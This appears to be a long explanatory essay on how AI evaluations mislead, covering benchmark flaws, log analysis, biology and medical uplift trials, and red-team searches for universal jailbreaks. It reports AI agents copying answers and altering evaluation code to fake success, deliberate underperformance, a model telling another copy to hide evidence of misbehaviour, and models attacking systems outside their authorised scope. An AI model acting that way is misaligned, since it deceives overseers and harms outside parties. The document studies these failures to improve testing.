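ability = max s(c) ≥ best score observed

Testers can try only a few set-ups, so their best result is a lower bound on ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% showed that it could reach at least 13.3%. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the harness lacks a tool, that the agent ran out of time, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

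The bound can be very loose. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The company is reporting on its own product, but a large jump from a change of harness is no longer surprising.

A low score therefore supports an absence claim, such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack", only to the extent that evaluators elicited the model's full capability. Evaluators can strengthen the claim by trying several harnesses and larger budgets and reporting where the score stops rising. However, they risk tailoring the harness to the particular test questions. METR avoids this by choosing and adjusting its harness on a small development set before running the model on separate tasks.

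The inequality holds only if the successes are genuine, since a model that copied its answers may have less ability than its score suggests. The bound also concerns the best possible set-up, so a company that runs the model with a worse harness than the test used may get worse results.

### Flawed tests near the top of the scale

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark with 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is a real bug or feature request that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of code changes). The patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests of the fix and breaks nothing that worked before.

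By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked fixes for three.

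OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated the share at between 5% and 10%.

If no model could pass any of those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model scoring 80.9% would already have solved about 97% of the other 418. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months amounts to 30 problems, far fewer than the 82 with flaws.

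However, models pass some of the flawed problems, which makes high scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history. A model that solves 400 problems scores 80%. If none of the 400 are flawed, it has solved 96% of the 418 problems without flaws. If 31 are flawed, it has solved 88%. A score of 90% would have to include at least 32 flawed problems.

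A model may well pass such tests by remembering the answers. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later also found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems.

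### Whether a project would accept the patch

Tests lower a model's score when they reject correct patches, and they can raise it when they accept patches that a project would turn down. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, from three of the 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell them whether a patch came from a person or a model.

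Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, and maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the fault.

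The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result therefore doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do, but it is evidence against reading a 60% score as "the model can resolve 60% of a project's issues".

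The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 different problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had chosen problems on which failures were common, and a maintainer may refuse a patch for its style even if it works. The sample of 27 problems is also small, and finding one such problem is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

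### Reading the logs

Graders can find out how an agent got its result by reading its log, which records what it received, what it did at each step and what it submitted. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that no one should trust an agent's score without reading the log. In the cases they collect, agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts, copied fixes from a project's later history and altered the evaluation code to report success. People reading logs have also found scores that were too low because a tool was missing or the grading was too strict.

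Their own case study concerns τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had language models review the logs, and checked the results by hand. They found errors or ambiguous instructions in half of the 50 tasks. Removing these raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both figures equal about ten tasks, so the agents had been failing nearly all of the flawed ones. Since the search began with tasks that agents failed, removing a hard but fair task by mistake would also have raised the score. The manual check reduces that risk, and another research group had independently found many of the same errors.

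The logs also showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar scores on the benchmark. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break company policy, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to search for cheating, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports them, since its estimate would have been over 270 hours without such a search. An answer copied from a test's hidden files does not help predict performance where no such files exist. Others say that only the outcome matters and that finding a shortcut is a skill too, which may be true in some jobs.

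Cost and reliability are more serious objections to the method. Logs can run to millions of words, so evaluators use language models to read them, and those models make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the models' labels against human judgements on logs that were not used to write the models' instructions. They also advise evaluators to count suspicious behaviour separately in passed and failed attempts, since cheating in a failed attempt does not inflate the score.

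OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this, but warned that a future model that showed much less misbehaviour might have learned to evade detection.

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that a test can affect outside systems if its isolation fails. OpenAI afterwards built an evaluation of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The zero is more reassuring the more cases were run. By the rule of three, 30 cases with no violations would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

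### Comparisons that survive a change of set-up

A harness can add 36 points and a scoring rule can multiply a result by 24, so someone might reasonably call such scores meaningless. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing sweeping conclusions about AI progress from as few as 14 samples. It also points out a poor fit in METR's early results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task that took them two to four hours.

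These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they matter much less when comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 59 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours. METR recalculated the later model's horizon with other curves, without the public tasks and with a correction for errors in the task lengths. The lowest estimate from combining these changes was about 5 hours, still five times the earlier model's horizon. But the same uncertainty makes it pointless to rank Claude Opus 4.6 against GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours looks roughly on par.

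The size of an improvement is less certain than its direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

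Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's own coverage, explained that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. A better harness can also make models hard to compare by bringing all their scores close to 100%. If the Strands Agents result is right, the benchmark can no longer separate Claude Opus 5 from Astra once both have a good harness.

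In METR's study of maintainers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51 and Claude Opus 4 on 60. The maintainers confirmed the large improvement from the first model to the second, but accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The nine extra passes came mostly from patches that worked but were too badly written to accept.

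A comparison between models can give the same result on every harness and still be a poor guide to progress in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend would predict, and that the gap is growing. METR has since run new evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised them from a magazine report. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

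## From a model's test score to what people do with it: trials in biology and medicine

A model that does well on biology questions might help an untrained person make a virus, or it might give advice that the person cannot use. Testing the model alone cannot show which. Researchers have run randomised trials that assign some people at random to use a model and others to work without one. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps. In two such trials, one in a biology laboratory and one on medical advice, the models helped people far less than one would have expected from the models' own scores.

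### Models compared with expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published it in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctorates wrote the test's 322 questions to cover practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* explains that the experts could use the internet and answered questions only in their own specialities. Even so, o3 outscored 94% of them on those questions.

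The experts could average 22.1% and still be right about most of the virology, because each question lists several statements and the answer must pick out all the true ones and no others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format with between 4 and 10 statements per question. Someone who judges each of ten statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get only 35% of such questions right.

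Whether models beat experts also depends on the test. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that all the models it compared scored above the human average of 40% on another set of SecureBio's virology questions. But when OpenAI asked the models to find the errors in laboratory protocols and answer in their own words, they all scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

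Developers use the VCT as evidence about risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, describes its model's score as roughly equal to that of human experts. Inferring danger from such a score requires assuming that a person could use the model's answers to get results in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that assumption in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

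The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous topics. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The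 ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

Other measurements point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with AI models. After seeing the low completion rates for whole tasks, they fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. It estimated that access to AI models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%.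 Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than a planned one would be, but the interval's upper limit still makes a threefold average benefit to novices unlikely.

Records of the participants' conversations suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with models asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because video shows handwork better than text does. Some people may have used the models badly, as 40% of those with models never uploaded an image to one. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

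These findings apply to the models of mid-2025, mainly o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. A later model might well make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles, but it would not improve anyone's manual skill in the lab. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

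### The same kind of help in a written test

In written tests, novices gained much more from models of the same period. Zhang and colleagues gave people without a scientific background questions from the VCT and other biology benchmarks, with models for some tasks and only the internet for others. On the VCT, they scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. Only ten people took these tests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an increase of this size suggests that novices can draw on much of a model's knowledge. So some of what held back the people in the laboratory must have been specific to laboratory work.

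Zhang and colleagues report that, across all their tests, models made novices "4.16 times more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio. It corresponds to a rise in correct answers from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as many. It is not directly comparable to the laboratory trial's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates.

Novices with models still scored lower on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology questions, than the models did alone (42.2% versus 60.5%). Novices with models did beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants had found some of its questions online. Models made no measurable difference on a long virology design task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. An omission from the participants' instructions makes that comparison less reliable,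 but the result is consistent with the idea that a model adds little when people already have the information it would have supplied.

### Medical advice from chatbots

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. A randomised trial at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested whether such tools help people make medical decisions. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, led the trial.

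The trial had 1,298 participants from the general public. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each participant had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they liked, and most chose a search engine.

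When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% (The Express Tribune, 2026). People using the same models identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). They chose the right action in less than 44%, which Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes as no better than the control group. They identified conditions less often than people using search engines, who did so more than 40% of the time.

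The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three ways the conversations went wrong. People often did not know what information to give the model. The models gave very different answers to slightly different descriptions. They also mixed good advice with bad, and people struggled to tell the two apart. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives an example in which two people described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly having the worst headache ever, and the model correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Some participants also ignored correct diagnoses.

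A rough calculation shows how these losses add up. Suppose that people tell the model what it needs to know 60% of the time, and accept a correct diagnosis 60% of the time. Leaving aside anyone who finds the answer without the model, the share who end up with the right condition is

0.949 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34

which is close to the real result, although the two figures of 60% are invented. A model with perfect medical knowledge would raise the total only to 36%. A model that asked better questions could raise it much further, but a benchmark that supplies all the facts at once gives no credit for asking.

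### Whether newer chatbots do better

The Oxford researchers ran their trial in late 2024, and AI companies have released several generations of models since. Hua and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026, though on a much smaller scale and without real patients. They wrote four cases in which a patient begins with a vague message and reveals the serious facts later, and sent the messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

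In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient who reported vomiting and possible food poisoning later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. None of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or medication. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask questions before advising, none of the first replies gave home-care advice. However, only one of the three models asked this patient about illness or medication at the start.

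These conversations suggest that the Oxford result is partly due to models asking too few questions, and not only to users saying too little. They do not show how often patients would come to harm, because the 12 conversations covered only four cases and each ran only once. The models corrected a patient's dangerous plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking care, in 8 of the 9 conversations where one came up.

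Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a product for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

### Cartwright on when a result transfers

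Long before these trials, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright studied the problem of applying a trial's result elsewhere. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) separates three claims that people often confuse: "It works somewhere", "It works in general" and "It will work for us". A good randomised trial can establish the first, but decision-makers need the third.

Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers about diet and provided extra food for their children. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators credited between half and three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. After six years of a similar project in Bangladesh, malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere, even though carers there knew more about nutrition. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of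 the usual meals, which went to someone else. Teaching the mothers was not enough because other people decided what the children ate. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge of the women's work.

Cartwright uses a simple equation to explain what a trial measures. For each person u,

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

Y is the outcome, and in the laboratory trial X would be 1 for a person with a model and 0 for a person without one. The term b(u) is the difference the model makes to person u's outcome, and a(u) and W(u) cover everything else that affects it. Random assignment makes a and W equal on average in the two groups, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the average of b among the participants. But b depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the other things that must be in place for the cause to have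 its effect, so its average can be different in another group of people.

Suppose a model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points for people who can spot its mistakes, and does nothing for anyone else. If one novice in ten can spot them, the average benefit for novices is 2 points, which a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss. If eight trained biologists in ten can, their average benefit is 16 points. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more experience of biology gained more from the models. However, they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and they had few skilled people to compare, since 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience.

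In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright argues that a result from one place is evidence about another only if the cause can play the same role in both places and the support factors it needs are present in the new one. Both requirements can be made fairly specific for AI.

| Established result | Conclusion someone might draw | Supporting facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 outscored virologists on the VCT | A novice with o3 could produce a virus | The novice can describe the problem, recognise wrong answers, do the handwork and obtain the materials |
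| Novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks no more often than those without | Models of late 2026 would not help novices either | The earlier trial did not miss a real benefit; newer models make similar mistakes; novices have not become better at using them |
| The same laboratory result | Skilled biologists would gain nothing | The obstacles that stopped novices also stop trained people |
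| People who used chatbots in late 2024 made no better medical decisions than people without them | A patient would gain nothing from a chatbot today | Newer chatbots are no better at drawing out the facts; patients describe their own symptoms no better than participants described written ones |

### What the trials leave out

Trials with people are closer to real use than benchmarks are, but their results still come from particular participants, tasks and dates. Cartwright (2011) points out that the features that help a trial show that a treatment caused an effect do not make it a better basis for generalising. Most of the people in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and let participants practise the stages separately. Someone working alone would have to obtain the equipment and join the stages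 together, so the trial may overstate how often such a person would succeed. On the other hand, participants could not study outside the sessions, ask an expert for help or continue past eight weeks, as a determined person could.

The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill. A real patient can notice a symptom that is not in any scenario, but may also be frightened, in pain or reluctant to believe bad news. The trial cannot show which of these differences matters more.

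The errors in a benchmark also depend on who will use the model. As a measure of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, the VCT probably overstates the effect, because its questions are already well framed and it does not test manual work. For skilled users, it is unclear whether the VCT overstates or understates the effect, because separate scores for an expert and a model are not enough to predict how well they will do together. Suppose an expert can answer 22% of a set of questions and a model 44%. An expert who accepts every answer from the model also scores 44%. If the two know the answers to different questions, and the expert always recognises which answer is right, they could reach 66% together. An expert who often overrules the model when it is right could score below 44%.

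The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states both a benefit and a drawback for doctors who use models. Biologists who use models may see a similar mix, but a trial with novices cannot show whether they do. A company with a threshold for biological risk would also need to run trials with trained biologists, since they may be the most likely to benefit from a model's advice and the most able to act on it.

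## Red-teaming a safeguard: what a break shows and what the absence of one shows

Participants in the biology and medical trials tried to get useful help from a model, whereas a red team tries to get help that the model's developer means to withhold. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a subject, so whoever finds one has something close to a model without safeguards. Anthropic has run two large public searches for universal jailbreaks against one family of safeguards. Participants found none in the first and one in the second.

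### Two searches for a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguard and the first search. The safeguard is a pair of classifiers, separate models that label text as allowed or forbidden. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the main model's answer as it is written and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content.

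The first search was a bounty programme that paid up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. The second was a week-long public demonstration, whose results Anthropic added to its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours over seven days |
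| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader |
| Safeguard | A prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot | Apparently a later version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four participants, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

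In both searches, an answer passed if it gave enough of the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The bounty's grading program scored each answer against a list of key points, and the pass mark was half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards. Of the 113 reports participants submitted, nine passed on more than six of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report passed on more than five questions.

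The number of breaks in the demonstration also depends on how a break is defined. Four people got through all eight questions, but Anthropic considered only one of their methods universal and another borderline. All four succeeded on the sixth or seventh day, so if Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have had a second test with no breaks to report.

So many conditions changed between the two searches that nobody can say which of them let the participants through. The later safeguard refused far less, which may have made it easier to beat. But the two results are compatible even if the safeguards were equally strong. Suppose that each participant in both searches had the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak, 1 in 339. The probability that all 183 active participants in the bounty would fail is then

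(1 − 1/339)^183 ≈ 0.58

A clean record was therefore more likely than not. By the rule of three, 183 failures give an upper bound of 1.6% on each participant's chance of success. At that rate, five or six of the 339 people in the demonstration would have found a universal jailbreak. These calculations assume that participants were equally skilled and independent, which they surely were not.

Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold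 increase. The time to the first break is often more informative than whether a break occurred, because it indicates how much effort an attack would take, though it also depends on who is attacking.

*Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's paper on the successor to these classifiers, reports one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. That effort is less than half the estimate for either earlier search. The paper also gives a rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but a tester could lower this rate by sending many small variations on an idea that does not work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

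### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

Suppose an expert spends a week attacking a model, sends it 100 requests and fails. Each request depends on the answers to the previous ones, and all of them depend on what this expert knows. If the expert has never thought of the approach that would work, the hundredth request is no more likely to succeed than the first. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial needs a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and must share nothing from the first.

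The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as one trial. With 95% confidence, a hundred independent failures would show that the chance of success per trial is below about 3%, while one failure would show only that it is below 95%.

A failed campaign can still be much better evidence than a clean benchmark, because a good campaign is far more likely than a single prompt to expose a flaw. Its worth depends on two rates:

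q₁ = the chance that the procedure produces a break if the system is unsafe

q₀ = the chance that it produces a break if the system is acceptably safe

The search fails with probability 1 − q₁ in the first case and 1 − q₀ in the second. The ratio of these probabilities is a likelihood ratio, and its logarithm gives the evidence for safety in bits:

evidence from a failed search = log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

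Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the system is acceptably safe. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is 3.17 bits. Someone who was 50% confident that the system is acceptably safe should now be 90% confident. An evaluator would need about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure to get as much evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85. The ratio is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, or 0.58 bits, so the same person should move only from 50% to 60%. Five independent campaigns of this kind give 2.92 bits in total, still less than a single campaign of the better kind. If both rates were 0.9, a failed search would be no evidence. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.

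If the scoring rule is too generous, a procedure can often "succeed" against an acceptably safe system, which makes a break weaker evidence that a system is unsafe. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants in the bounty had mostly exploited the grading. Their answers matched enough key points to score well, but many were much less useful than the unguarded model's. If a procedure succeeds against unsafe systems at a rate of 0.9 and against acceptably safe ones at a rate of 0.1, a break favours the hypothesis that the system is unsafe by 9 to 1. If the second rate is 0.85, the ratio falls to 1.06 to 1.

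### Checking the search on a system with a known flaw

Evaluators cannot learn either rate from a failed search. To estimate q₁, they need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. Guessing q₁ instead can make them overconfident. If they assume that q₁ is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and q₀ is 0.1, a failed search gives 0.85 bits rather than 3.17, which justifies 64% confidence rather than 90%. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

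A model with no safeguards would make a poor control, because nearly any competent campaign would succeed against it. Evaluators need to know whether their search can find a well-hidden flaw. The system in Anthropic's demonstration is now known to have had one, a universal jailbreak that one of 339 participants found. By that measure, q₁, the chance of finding the flaw, is about 0.3% for one participant working alone, so one person's failure is almost no evidence that a system has no such flaw. Together, the participants found the flaw within seven days, but they would have missed it if the search had ended after five.

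Sharma and colleagues ran a check of this kind on individual prompts. They gave a sample of the bounty prompts to a model without any safety training. Only about 16% produced an answer that passed, probably because participants had changed the questions so much in trying to get past the safeguards. With both classifiers in place, the figure was 0.5%. About five in six of the prompts would have failed anyway, so the second figure alone makes the classifiers look more effective than they were.

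The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because evaluators need a system they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is at most 0.3, a failed search gives at least log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. A positive control can also be misleading if only the model under test recognises the evaluation, since its q₁ would then be lower than the control's.

### What a successful attack leaves open

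A reproduced break shows that a system can fail, but not how often it does. Participants in Anthropic's demonstration exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system and found one universal jailbreak. Dividing one by the number of messages would not estimate the risk from ordinary users, who are not looking for jailbreaks, or from attackers, because one attacker could publish a method for thousands of others to copy.

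A break also doesn't show that anyone could do harm with the answers. When Anthropic tested its model on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, some jailbreaks cut its score from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards may receive worse advice. The effect varied between methods, and Anthropic expects attackers could find ones that do less damage to the model's abilities. Participants in the demonstration also had a grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

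Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to connect partial success to harm. They suppose that making a weapon takes several steps, and that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, the success rate of the best participant in the bounty. Leaving aside partial answers, the chance of getting detailed answers about all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its weakest assumption is that success on each step is independent of the others, because someone with a universal jailbreak would get answers about nearly all of them.

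Counting breaks is also a poor way to find out which of two models is safer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support their conclusions. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and the rates must measure those quantities accurately.

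They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive for two years on a new treatment than survive for three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Red teams can easily make a similar mistake. Suppose one team tries each harmful request once, while another tries it 50 times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, the first team will report a success rate of about 2% and the second about 64% for the same model.

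To make the rates comparable, the teams would have to agree on what counts as harmful, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what resources attackers have. They would also need a judge that applies the definition of harm correctly. The definition itself has to capture real harm, because a team that defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" could measure the rate perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

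Prompts written to break older models can exaggerate a newer model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. But other models had written those prompts specifically to break earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. In a second test, automated attackers could adapt their approach to the model's answers, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, which is stronger evidence of an improvement.

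### The model and the product

Many red-team results come from testing a model without the safeguards it has in a product. OpenAI, for instance, ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without classifiers and says they measure only one layer of protection. Readers who treat such results as a test of the whole product may be wrongly alarmed or reassured.

In September 2026, AISI reported on whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the scope of a security test. The models worked in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. A supply chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

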